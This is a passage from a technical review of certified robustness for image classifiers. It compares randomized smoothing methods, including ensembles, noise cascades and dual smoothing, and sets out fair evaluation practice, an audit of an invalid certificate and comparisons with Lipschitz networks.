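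SmoothAdv and the noise search of Sun and colleagues also train on deliberately difficult examples, but both lower accuracy at radius zero. Here that accuracy rose slightly, although with 500 test images the gain could be due to chance.

### Averaging several networks

Ensembles can also help at all radii. In their work on variance reduction, Horváth and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting point and averaged their scores. With k networks, the variance of the margin between two labels falls to a share

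(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k

of its original value, where ζ is the correlation between networks. If ζ = 0.5, ten networks leave 55% of the variance, and no number of networks can leave less than 50%. These are their CIFAR-10 results at σ = 0.5:

| Training | Networks | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 | 0.535 | 65.8% | 42.2% | 22.0% | 10.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 0.648 | 69.0% | 49.8% | 29.8% | 15.0% |
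| Consistency | 1 | 0.708 | 63.2% | 48.8% | 36.0% | 22.4% |
| Consistency | 10 | 0.756 | 65.0% | 49.4% | 38.6% | 26.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 1 | 0.707 | 52.6% | 46.0% | 37.2% | 28.0% |
| SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.730 | 52.4% | 45.8% | 38.8% | 30.4% |

Accuracy at radius zero rises with Gaussian training and Consistency and stays about the same with SmoothAdv. A narrower spread hurts accuracy on images that the average network gets wrong, but when one network gets an image wrong, most of the others may get it right, and averaging then corrects the error.

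An ensemble of ten needs ten times as many network runs as a single network. Using the same computation to run a single network on more noisy copies helps much less at most radii. Horváth and colleagues save time by stopping early when the first few networks agree. For one ensemble of ten, stopping when the first two agreed kept 81% of the gain in ACR and made certification 3.25 times as fast.

### Why each image cannot simply have its own σ

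Certifying each test image at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius does not avoid the noise trade-off, because it breaks the guarantee. Suppose an image gets a radius of 1.2 at σ = 1.0. An attacker changes it by 0.3, and the same search now selects σ = 0.25. The certificate covers only the classifier smoothed with σ = 1.0, so the classifier now in use may return a different label. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) likewise states that the original and the perturbed image must share one smoothed classifier and one noise distribution. Keeping the best of three radii also raises the failure probability to as much as 3α.

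Many published accuracy curves also combine results from several classifiers, because the papers report, at each radius, the result of whichever σ does best there. Jeong and Shin object that no actual classifier has this curve. In Hedayatnia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 table, for example, the fine-tuned baseline's entries up to radius 0.5 come from a classifier with 79.0% accuracy at radius zero, but the entries for 0.75 and 1.0 come from one with 72.8%.

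A proof could try to allow for the change in σ, but Súkeník and colleagues showed that this works only for tiny changes. Let σ₀ be the noise level at the original image, σ₁ a lower level at the perturbed one, and d the number of pixel values. If p_A is all that is known, no certificate can cover the perturbed image when

ln(σ₁²/σ₀²) + 1 − σ₁²/σ₀² < 2 ln(1 − p_A) / d.

For small changes, this means σ can fall by at most a fraction of about √(ln(1/(1 − p_A))/d). With p_A = 0.999, the limit is 4.7% for CIFAR-10 and 0.6% for ImageNet, however close the two images are.

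The reason is that Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length. On CIFAR-10 the length is about 27.7 at σ = 0.5 and 24.9 at σ = 0.45, with a standard deviation of only about 0.35. The noisy copies of an image at these two noise levels barely overlap, so a network could label nearly all of them correctly at one level and nearly all of them wrongly at the other.

Súkeník and colleagues also give a valid method that varies σ. They limit how fast σ can change with distance, then compute the radius for the worst σ that the limit allows. In high dimensions, the limit has to be very strict.

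More recent work adapts both the shape and the scale of the noise to each image. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) uses an image's nearest neighbours to set the direction of the noise and certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball. The same requirement applies, because a perturbed image may have different neighbours and therefore different noise.

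### Trying the highest noise first

Jeong and Shin's cascade uses several noise levels and keeps a valid guarantee. It starts with σ = 1.0 and accepts a label if the classifier predicts it for more than half of the noisy copies. Otherwise it tries σ = 0.5, then 0.25.

The certificate has to rule out a change at every stage the image passed through. Suppose an image has no majority at σ = 1.0 and gets its label at σ = 0.5, where the radius for that stage alone is 0.8. If a wrong label could have had up to 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0, a perturbation of 0.25 might give that label a majority there, so the certified radius is 0.25 instead of 0.8.

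A wrong majority at σ = 1.0 also ends the search before a more accurate stage can correct it. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the denoiser. One loss rewards the correct label, except on noisy copies that the classifier confidently mislabels. Another, the anti-consistency loss, applies when two noisy copies get the same wrong label, and pushes the prediction for one of them away from that label. This can scatter the votes that would have formed a wrong majority, so the image moves on to a lower σ.

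On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned cascade has 79.6% accuracy at radius zero, 40.5% at 0.5 and 8.8% at 2.0. The single denoised classifier at σ = 1.0 has 48.6%, 32.5% and 6.4% at the same radii. But at radius 0.5, the cascade's accuracy is about 10 percentage points lower than that of the denoised classifier at σ = 0.5.

Choosing the settings by ACR would again reduce accuracy on hard images. Without the anti-consistency loss, the cascade has a higher ACR (0.666 against 0.645), but its accuracy at radius zero is 2.0 points lower.

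### Certifying the choice of σ

*Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the researchers who criticised ACR, lets σ differ widely between images but requires it to be constant around each one. Let R_σ be the distance within which the rule for choosing σ picks the same value, and R_c the ordinary certified radius at that σ. The prediction cannot change within the smaller of these distances, because every perturbed image there uses the same σ and the system behaves exactly like a standard smoothed classifier. The proofs are also written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

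The paper attributes its flexibility to a proof that avoids the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Súkeník and colleagues used. But σ being locally constant seems to matter more, because the original Neyman–Pearson argument gives the same radius when σ doesn't vary within the region.

To certify R_σ, the method treats the choice of σ as a classification problem and smooths that too:

1. Run a second network, the estimator, on copies of the image with noise of standard deviation 1.0. It chooses between σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and the majority choice gets a certified radius R_σ.
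2. Run the classifier on noisy copies at the chosen σ to get a label and a radius R_c.
3. Return the label with the smaller radius.

Each certification has a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α. This barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.290 to 2.288 for a bound on p_A of about 0.99 at σ = 1.0 and N = 100,000. The extra network is a bigger drawback, because it makes certifying a CIFAR-10 image take 60% longer (22.6 seconds instead of 14.1).

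(Another method has almost the same name. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, address the way certifiable radii shrink as images get larger.)

### What the estimator learns about hard images

The estimator's training data come from certifying each training image at every candidate σ, with only 100 noisy copies. The formula exp(R_i)/Σ exp(R_j) converts the radii into target probabilities. For example, radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 give targets of 14%, 71% and 14%, while radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give 32%, 36% and 32%. The estimator therefore learns most strongly from images for which the wrong σ would greatly reduce the certified radius.

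This training leaves out images with a radius of zero at every σ, which is harmless if no σ could certify them. But if the bound uses the usual α of 0.001, an image needs at least 66 correct copies out of 100 to get any radius. The training would then also leave out many images with a p_A between 0.5 and 0.66 that the right σ could certify. Another loss makes the estimator's choice more stable under noise. Its weight is proportional to the image's radius, so it also helps hard images least.

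### Results against a single noise level

The CIFAR-10 results below all use a diffusion denoiser and N = 10,000. The fixed classifiers have no fine-tuning.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
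| Dual, no fine-tuning | 68.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 12.7% | 4.7% | 3.5% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |

The abstract of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* highlights relative gains of 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 over the cascade. In absolute terms, these are 6.1 and 5.7 percentage points. At radius zero, the cascade is 6.0 points ahead.

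Even without fine-tuning, a fixed σ of 0.5 beats the fine-tuned dual method at every radius in the table up to 1.25. But the dual method still certifies some images beyond 1.60, the largest radius σ = 0.5 can certify. It also beats a fixed σ of 1.0 at every radius shown, but only after fine-tuning. A fair test of input-dependent noise would require fine-tuning the fixed-σ classifiers too.

The pattern on ImageNet is similar:

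| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

At radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, the dual method's reported relative gains over the cascade are 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, it is 8.2 points behind the cascade. Labelling the training images for the estimator took about 5,400 GPU-hours.

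The estimator probably causes much of the problem. A hard image may need σ = 0.25, but the estimator has to detect this under noise of 1.0, and a small R_σ limits the final radius even if the classifier does well. Restricting the choice to σ = 0.25 and 0.5 lets the estimator use noise of 0.5. Without fine-tuning, this version has 78.4% accuracy at radius zero, 4.9 points more than the fixed σ of 0.5. Its certified accuracy is 1.0 point lower at radius 0.5 and 2.7 points lower at 1.0, and it loses all certificates beyond radius 1.60.

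### Leaving hard images uncertified

Another approach certifies only the images that are easy under noise and sends the rest to an accurate network that has no guarantee. In *Robust and Accurate*, Horváth and colleagues use a smoothed selector to decide which network handles each image. The selector measures how uncertain the robust network is on the noisy copies and compares this with a threshold. As in the dual method, the certified radius is the smaller of the selector's and the classifier's.

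On ImageNet, with a robust network at σ = 0.5, the threshold has this effect:

| Threshold | Accuracy on clean images | Radius 0.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accurate network only) | 83.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 80.0% | 33.6% | 28.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.3 | 68.8% | 48.4% | 39.2% | 32.8% |
| 1.0 (robust network only) | 57.2% | 51.6% | 42.2% | 34.6% |

At a threshold of 0.1, accuracy on clean images is 22.8 points higher than with the robust network alone, but certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 18 points lower. The paper lists 80.0% as certified accuracy at radius zero, but the selector reliably sends only 45% of the images to the robust network, so at most 45% can be certified at any radius above zero.

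## How should certified defences be compared on CIFAR-10?

A fair comparison gives certified accuracy at every radius for each noise level, uses similar training and certification resources for every method, and includes enough published data for others to recompute the scores. The certificates also need to be valid, and a 2026 audit showed that some are not.

### How papers have ranked methods

Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers from four large conferences. All 13 proposed general-purpose smoothing methods and used the standard certification procedure. Of the ten that customised the network or its training and claimed the best results, only three had higher certified accuracy than earlier methods at every radius. Sun and colleagues say the other seven claims rest on ACR alone, because those papers reported ACR but did not improve accuracy at every radius.

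That is a strict test, because a paper whose method led at seven of eight radii would fail it. The seven papers also include Chen and colleagues' work on input-specific sampling, which mainly contributes a way to distribute noisy copies between images. The survey is therefore good evidence that few methods improved accuracy at every radius, but weaker evidence that each claim rested on ACR.

Some researchers still use ACR. In September 2025, Hedayatnia and colleagues claimed the best results in both certified accuracy and ACR, and *KAN-Robust-Bench* reported ACR in 2026. Others rely on certified accuracy. The main results of *Dual Randomized Smoothing* are certified accuracies at up to 11 radii, and *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* measures certified accuracy only at radius 0.25. Nobody appears to have repeated the survey for 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear which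 practice is more common.

### Comparing the distribution of p_A

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for ACR. The first is the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large N such as 100,000. Unlike the certified accuracy curve, it includes images with p_A below 0.5, and it makes scores for a different N or α easy to predict.

Suppose a small device can afford only 100 noisy copies per image, and its user accepts α = 0.01. To find certified accuracy at radius 0.5 for a network with σ = 1.0:

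1. Calculate the p_A that the radius needs in principle, which is Φ(0.5/1.0) = 0.691.
2. Find the smallest count out of 100 whose Clopper–Pearson bound reaches that value. With 80 correct copies the bound is just below 0.691, and with 81 it is about 0.70, so the image needs 81.
3. Look up the share of test images with a p_A of at least 0.81. For Sun and colleagues' own method it is 31.6%, which is the predicted certified accuracy.

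The third step treats 0.81 as a sharp cut-off, although the number of correct copies varies from run to run. An image with a p_A of 0.75 gets at least 81 correct copies about 10% of the time, and one with a p_A of 0.85 gets fewer than 81 about 11% of the time. These errors largely cancel if similar numbers of images lie on either side of the cut-off.

The conversion also works from published accuracy tables, because a p_A of 0.81 corresponds to a radius of 0.88 at σ = 1.0. Interpolating between the published accuracies at 0.75 and 1.0 gives these predictions for radius 0.5:

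| Method (σ = 1.0) | N = 100,000, α = 0.001 | N = 100, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 36.5% | 26.5% |
| Consistency | 37.8% | 31.8% |
| CAT-RS | 37.2% | 32.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 36.5% | 32.5% |

The last figure is about one percentage point above the 31.6% that Sun and colleagues read directly from the distribution, so conversions from a table are only approximate. They still show that Gaussian training ties with Sun and colleagues' method when N is 100,000 but falls about 6 points behind when N is 100, because more images have a p_A between 0.69 and 0.81 under Gaussian training.

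Predictions for a larger N are less reliable. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the correct label, p_A could be 0.99994 or 0.9999999, and these values give very different radii at N = 10 million.

Sun and colleagues count one network as better than another only if, at every threshold from 0.5 to 1, it has a larger share of images with p_A above that threshold. The better network then has higher expected certified accuracy at every radius, for any N and α. The rule applies only to networks with the same σ, because the same p_A gives a larger radius when σ is larger.

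Comparing certified accuracy at every radius leaves most pairs of methods unranked. Sun and colleagues compare seven methods at three noise levels, which makes 63 pairs. One method has the higher certified accuracy at every reported radius in only nine of them. Gaussian training isn't ranked against any other method at any noise level, because it always has the highest accuracy at radius zero and the lowest at the largest radius.

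Some of the nine rankings are also fragile. At σ = 0.25, Sun and colleagues' method leads CAT-RS at every reported radius, but by only 0.1 percentage points at a radius of 0.75. That lead disappears when the method's accuracy is averaged over three training runs, which gives 48.15% against 48.2% for CAT-RS. A more practical rule would be to report the range of radii over which each method leads and ignore differences smaller than the sampling error.

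The rule also treats all values of p_A below 0.5 the same. A network with a p_A of 0.45 on half its hard images ranks no higher than one with a p_A of zero on all of them, although the first may need only a little more training to classify that half correctly.

### Taking the best noise level at each radius

The second proposal applies when N and α are fixed. For each radius, it takes the highest certified accuracy that a method reaches at any noise level. Sun and colleagues point out that researchers already evaluate deterministic certified training in this way, by choosing a radius first and then training the best network for it. Their published CIFAR-10 figures give these curves, with the noise level in brackets:

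| Radius | Gaussian training | CAT-RS | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3% (0.25) | 76.3% (0.25) | 76.6% (0.25) |
| 0.25 | 66.7% (0.25) | 68.1% (0.25) | 69.1% (0.25) |
| 0.5 | 50.0% (0.25) | 58.8% (0.25) | 59.3% (0.25) |
| 0.75 | 34.0% (0.5) | 48.2% (0.25) | 48.3% (0.25) |
| 1.0 | 23.8% (1.0) | 38.5% (0.5) | 38.9% (0.5) |
| 1.5 | 13.1% (1.0) | 27.1% (0.5) | 29.0% (0.5) |
| 2.0 | 6.0% (1.0) | 19.3% (1.0) | 20.6% (1.0) |
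| 2.5 | 2.3% (1.0) | 14.2% (1.0) | 16.1% (1.0) |

In this table, the method that Sun and colleagues designed to exploit the weakness of ACR has the highest accuracy of all seven methods at every reported radius from 0.25 upwards. Replacing ACR with this curve, as proposed, would therefore still rank their method first. At σ = 0.5, their method is 9.4 points behind Gaussian training at radius zero, but the curve doesn't show this loss because its value at radius zero comes from the σ = 0.25 network.

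That is reasonable for someone who knows which radius matters. If attacks are about 1.5 in size, the method is a good choice, and accuracy at radius zero is a secondary concern. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* used the σ = 1.0 network from this method as its specialist for large radii.

But a user deploys one classifier and, as Jeong and Shin object, no single classifier has this curve. In the CAT-RS column, the 76.3% accuracy at radius zero comes from a network that certifies nothing at 1.5, and the 27.1% at 1.5 comes from the σ = 0.5 network, which has 62.3% accuracy at radius zero. The σ = 0.5 network is 14.0 points below the curve at radius zero, 11.3 below at 0.25 and 8.3 below at 0.5. Choosing σ separately for each image doesn't close this gap, since even the fine-tuned system in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* stays below the best fixed noise level at small and medium radii.

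The curve showing the highest certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius is suitable for comparing training methods when the radius is known in advance, but it overstates what one classifier can do across all radii. A paper can print the full accuracy curve for each noise level, so that readers can see how each classifier performs and take the maximum themselves.

### What a comparison must fix or disclose

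Differences in resources can outweigh differences between methods. Most smoothing results for CIFAR-10 use a 110-layer residual network with about 1.7 million parameters. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* uses a denoiser with 50 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million. Papers should also state the number of noisy copies per image used in training, because using four copies instead of one raised Gaussian training's accuracy at radius zero by 3 to 5 points.

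Extra training data matters even more. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compares the same network trained with and without images generated by a diffusion model, using a deterministic certificate instead of smoothing. The generated images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at radius 0.14, from 58.8% to 68.0% at 0.28 and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 0.42. In the same paper, seven older designs trained with generated images differ by at most 2.3 points at each radius. A pre-trained denoiser gives a smoothed classifier a similar advantage by adding knowledge from a separate training run.

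Results copied from other papers can hide such differences. Hedayatnia and colleagues take their rivals' figures from the original papers and list SmoothAdv at 74.9% for radius 0.25. Sun and colleagues measured 65.6% for a SmoothAdv network at σ = 0.25. Salman and colleagues trained several networks under the name SmoothAdv, some with extra data, and this probably explains the 9-point gap.

N and α also have to match, since a different N can change which of two networks ranks higher. Hedayatnia and colleagues used N = 10,000, while many of the methods they compare against used 100,000. At σ = 0.5 and radius 1.0, the smaller N raises the required p_A from about 0.979 to 0.982, which probably lowers their own certified accuracy by around one point.

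A comparison should also check how each paper uses α. A certificate that also bounds the runner-up label's probability must account for the runner-up being chosen from the same noisy copies used for the bound. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reports that earlier work divided α incorrectly, and gives a counterexample to splitting it in half. Dividing α among all ten CIFAR-10 classes is safe, and at N = 100,000 it lowers the largest certifiable radius only from 3.81σ to 3.74σ.

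Radii are comparable only on the same pixel scale. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they do in many diffusion models, every change has twice the L2 size it has on the usual scale from 0 to 1, so a radius of 1.0 equals 0.5 on the usual scale. Standardising the colours causes a bigger difference. For its ImageNet network, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* reports σ = 0.25 and ImageNet normalisation, which divides pixel values by about 0.225. In pixel units, σ is 0.25 if the noise is added before normalisation but about 0.056 if it is added afterwards. Papers should therefore state whether they add noise before or after normalisation.

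The number of test images determines how small a difference a comparison can detect. At an accuracy of 50%, the standard error is 0.5 points with all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 2.2 points with 500, and 5 points with 100. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested 500 images, and their leads of 2.7 points at radius 0.75 and 3.8 points at radius 1.0 are too small to be conclusive. Small test sets also inflate curves that take the best noise level at each radius. If two equally good networks disagree on 10% to 20% of 500 images, reporting whichever scores higher adds about 0.6 to 0.8 points on average.

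Results also vary between training runs, though the standard deviation was below half a point in Sun and colleagues' repeated runs. That is small compared with most losses on hard images, but larger than many gaps between recent methods.

Finally, researchers should say how they chose their settings, since choosing by ACR can lower accuracy at radius zero. It is better to name the radii of interest in advance and choose settings by certified accuracy at those radii, measured on held-out training images. Researchers should choose settings for each rival method in the same way, because its published settings may have been the ones with the highest ACR.

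### Checking the certificate itself

These precautions help only if the certificate is correct. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) audits AuditVotes, a defence whose developers released code and a trained CIFAR-10 network. AuditVotes discards every noisy copy on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or less. It then computes p_A as a share of the remaining copies and puts it into the usual formula.

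The theorem doesn't justify this, because it limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the image moves. The share of remaining copies that get a given label is a ratio of two probabilities, and both change. If a filter discards nine out of ten noisy copies and 90% of the rest get the same label, the share is 0.9, but a noisy copy has only a 9% chance of both surviving the filter and getting that label.

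Khilji and colleagues give a simple counterexample. The input is a single number and σ = 1. The filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get label A, and copies above 1, which get label B. For the input −0.1, 18.4% of the copies fall below −1 and 13.6% fall above 1, so A has 57.6% of the remaining votes. The usual formula then gives a radius of 0.19. But the votes are tied at zero and B wins above it, so the true distance to a change of label is only 0.1.

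Keeping the discarded copies in the total fixes this. With the two probabilities 0.184 and 0.136, the full two-label formula gives (1/2)(−0.90 + 1.10) = 0.1, which is exactly right. This correction needs no extra runs of the network and leaves its predictions unchanged.

On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, at σ = 0.25 and N = 10,000, the results for radius 0.5 were:

| Calculation | Certified accuracy |
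|---|---|
| AuditVotes formula | 60.07% |
| Valid certificate for the same filtered classifier | 32.02% |
| Ordinary smoothing without the filter | 39.17% |

AuditVotes would rank above all seven methods in Sun and colleagues' table at this radius if the invalid figure were used. Its valid figure is 18 points below that of Gaussian training, although those networks benefited from a larger N. This network also did worse with the filter than with ordinary smoothing.

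A low valid certificate doesn't prove that the claimed radii are false, so Khilji and colleagues also searched within those radii for perturbations that change the label. They selected 128 images without looking at the network's output and used fresh noisy copies to confirm a label change for 12. The perturbations were 86% to 99% as large as a lower bound on the claimed radius. These 12 cases refute the certificate, but 12 in 128 is not an estimate of how often it fails across the dataset.

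The guarantee stays valid if a method applies a fixed processing step, such as denoising, after adding the noise. It may not hold if the method leaves some noisy copies out of the count, or replaces the real noisy copies with an approximation, as Lin and colleagues do to speed up certification.

One test that takes little compute is to run the certification code on a classifier with a flat decision boundary, where the exact distance to the boundary is known. No certified radius should exceed that distance, except for a small share of failures, expected to be at most α. The test can reveal mistakes in the code before anyone compares scores, but passing it doesn't prove that the code is correct.

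### The highest scores for smoothed classifiers

These are some of the strongest recent CIFAR-10 results at the radii that smoothing papers usually report:

| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothAdv, best published networks | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, best σ | 69.1% | 59.3% | 48.3% | 38.9% |

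Hedayatnia and colleagues quote the SmoothAdv row. It combines at least three networks, whose accuracies at radius zero range from 62.2% to 84.3%, and probably benefits from extra data. The third row also combines noise levels, but it uses only the 110-layer network, has no extra data, and covers all 10,000 test images.

The second row appears to come from a single classifier with 75.2% accuracy at radius zero. The classifier has the same 110-layer design, applied after a pre-trained diffusion denoiser, and was evaluated with N = 10,000 on 500 test images. It performs well at radius 1.0 mainly because it was fine-tuned on denoised images, which raised accuracy from 23.0% to 42.8% even without the new training loss.

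Sun and colleagues' method reaches 29.0% at radius 1.5, 20.6% at 2.0 and 16.1% at 2.5. An ensemble of ten SmoothAdv networks reached 30.4% at 1.5, but on 500 images, so the two are about equal at that radius. Higher scores may exist, especially at radius 0.25, where a denoiser with a large pre-trained classifier does well.

### When is a comparison with deterministic methods fair?

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches to L2 certification. A Lipschitz network's output changes by at most a fixed amount K for each unit of L2 distance between inputs. If the output is a single number f(x) whose sign gives the label, the label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)|/K from x. With more than two labels, the certified distance is the smallest one found by comparing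 the correct label with each of the others.

Multiplying the layers' limits gives a value for K, but this value can be far too high for an ordinary network. Designers therefore build layers from orthogonal matrices, which preserve distances, to keep K close to the network's real behaviour. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of these networks, certifying an input then takes a single run of the model. The certificate also holds with certainty.

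Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The table compares three such networks (AOL, BRONet and LipNeXt) with Sun and colleagues' smoothed classifier at σ = 0.25. The smoothing figures are interpolated, and the first column for smoothing gives certified accuracy at radius zero.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
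|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| Smoothed classifier | 1.7 million | no | 76.6% | 72.4% | 67.8% | 62.3% |

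Without extra data, the smoothed classifier roughly matches the best Lipschitz network at radius 0.14 and leads it by about 9 points at 0.28 and 13 at 0.42. The largest LipNeXt, trained on generated images, leads the smoothed classifier by 9 points at 0.14 and is slightly ahead at 0.28, but is more than 6 points behind at 0.42. Its scores were the highest for a deterministic method when Hu and colleagues published them in January 2026.

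Lipschitz networks also trade accuracy at small radii for accuracy at large ones. Among those trained without generated images, AOL has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.42 but the lowest clean accuracy. Enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 by 2.6 points.

A comparison between the two approaches is fair if both use the same norm, radius and pixel scale, and if the paper states the training data and how much computation it takes to certify an image. The small chance of a wrong smoothing certificate hardly affects the score. Running time matters much more, because an application that can run the network only once per image can't use standard smoothing, however high its certified accuracy.

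Scores for different norms need to be converted before they can be compared. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), which introduced BRONet, lists a deterministic method with 62.7% certified accuracy when an attacker can change every pixel value by up to 2/255. An L2 certificate covers all such changes only if its radius is at least 0.43, and BRONet certifies fewer than 42.5% of images at that radius. But the other method gives no guarantee against an L2 change of 0.43 concentrated in a few pixels, so neither score shows which network is better overall.

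### A worked reporting template

This template compares CAT-RS with Gaussian training at σ = 0.5, using figures mainly from Sun and colleagues. The missing entries are as useful as the completed ones.

| Item | CAT-RS against Gaussian training |
|---|---|
| Claim | CAT-RS certifies more images at radii above about 0.29, and fewer below |
| Network | The same 110-layer residual network for both |
| Training data | CIFAR-10 only; CAT-RS also needs a second network to set its targets |
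| Noise copies per image | 4 for both |
| Training time | 25 hours for CAT-RS, about 18 (estimated) for Gaussian training |
| Choice of settings | From the original papers; no shared selection rule |
| Certification | CERTIFY with N = 100,000, α = 0.001 and pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| Check of the certificate | Standard procedure with no filtering or approximation |
| Test images | 10,000; standard error of a difference about 0.7 points at radius zero |
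| Training runs | One for each method |
| Radius 0 | 62.3% against 68.7% |
| Radius 0.5 | 50.5% against 45.7% |
| Radius 1.0 | 38.5% against 23.7% |
| Radius 1.5 | 27.1% against 9.4% |
| Images with p_A below 0.5 | 37.7% against 31.3% |
| Images gained and lost at radius 0 | Missing; only the net loss of 640 is known |
| Accuracy on the worst class | Missing |
| ACR, if reported at all | 0.757 against 0.562 |
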